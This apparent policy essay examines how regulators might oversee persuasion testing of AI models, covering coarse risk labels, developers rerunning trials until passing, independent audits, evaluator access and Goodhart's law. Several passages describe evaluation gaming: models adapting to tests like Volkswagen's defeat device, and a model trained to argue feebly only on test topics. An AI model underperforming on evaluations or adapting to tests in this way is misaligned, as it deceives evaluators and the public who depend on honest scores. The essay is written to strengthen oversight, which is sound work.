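In April 2025, CDT told a California working group that labels such as "low" and "medium" have limited value on their own because they are too coarse to guide regulators and too vague for researchers to use. OpenAI abolished its "low" and "medium" labels that month, but this did not address the problem because it published no further detail about persuasion in their place. CDT also wanted developers to explain how they decide that they have reduced a risk enough to release a model, and to update their reports regularly as well as at major releases.

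CDT's comments also urged California to encourage outside experts to test models before release. One reason is that a developer can repeat a test until the model passes. Suppose a model's true effect is 11 points, and each trial has the same standard error as before. The result of a single trial would fall below the limit of 10 about 26% of the time. If the developer runs three trials and publishes the lowest result, the chance rises to 59%.

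Developers also have an interest in how the tests are designed. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI play a leading role in designing evaluations, which then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose.

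From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to the research lab MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But these audits may show only that a developer ran the tests it had promised to run. Those tests could still measure persuasion poorly, or the developer may not have promised to test for it.

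CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' practices much. A persuasion rule that covered only political messages might likewise miss a chatbot that persuades people to hand over their savings. CDT's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Even an honest, independent assessor would produce invalid scores with a poor evaluation.

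Access to a company's models and staff doesn't make a flawed test valid. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, responding to promises by leading AI companies to admit outside evaluators. A week earlier, more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full control over what they publish, disclose their methods and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted several evaluation organizations at each company, free to disagree in public. These conditions would make it harder to suppress a bad result, but they wouldn't ensure that a persuasion test has a suitable control group.

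Still, without access, outside evaluators cannot study records of real use or measure the full persuasive ability of a model whose safeguards make it refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that these evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. They add that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. For persuasion, appropriate access would have to include enough time to recruit and question several thousand people.

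### Acting on imperfect measures

Waiting for better measures usually favours whoever wants to release the model. CDT supports policies that produce evidence as well as policies that respond to it, and argues that the evidence lawmakers need will arrive too slowly unless they require companies to disclose more. A rule requiring a standard persuasion trial would fit this approach even if nobody yet knew what limit to set. The results would show how much models differ and how quickly their effects are growing.

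Gasser et al. think oversight already relies too much on measurement. Their main concern is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become uninformative once people aim for it. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognized an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly during it. Gasser et al. argue that AI models can similarly adapt to tests without anyone telling them to. Better tests don't solve the problem for long, since developers and models adapt to those too.

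They overstate how directly this happens when they write that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. In a human persuasion trial, the model normally stays fixed, and its scores affect later versions only if the developer trains on them. But if a release depends on the score, the developer has a reason to do so, for example by training the model to argue feebly only on the test topics.

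Gasser et al. call measurement unstable rather than useless, and they want to keep it with safeguards. They propose using several measures instead of a single score, regularly reviewing whether each one still tracks what it should, and letting every major evaluation framework expire unless someone revalidates it. Signs that a measure is decaying include a sudden rise to the maximum score, shrinking differences among the best models, and scores that improve while real-world results don't. In OpenAI's comparison with Reddit users, o1 was already nearing the maximum score.

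Using several measures can raise the chance of blocking a safe model. If any of five independent tests can block a release, and each wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, a safe model has a 23% chance of failing at least one. The regulator could instead treat a single failure as a reason to run a larger trial.

The two views differ most over fixed limits. Gasser et al. would rather specify who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence than require a numerical limit set in advance. That could work for reviewing a service already in use. It seems risky for a release decision, because a developer under commercial pressure can usually find a reason to go ahead, and a limit agreed in advance is harder to argue with. A limit that expires after a year would keep that advantage and require the regulator to check whether the test still works.

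A regulator can also treat high and low scores from a developer's own trial differently, because the high ones are more believable. Developers who need a low score have many ways to get one, such as choosing a weak prompt or training on the test topics, but little reason to exaggerate how manipulative their model is. A high score could therefore justify a temporary hold on the release while an independent group repeats the trial with new topics. The regulator should demand stronger evidence before accepting a low score as proof that a model is safe, including a test by someone who tried to make the model as persuasive as possible.
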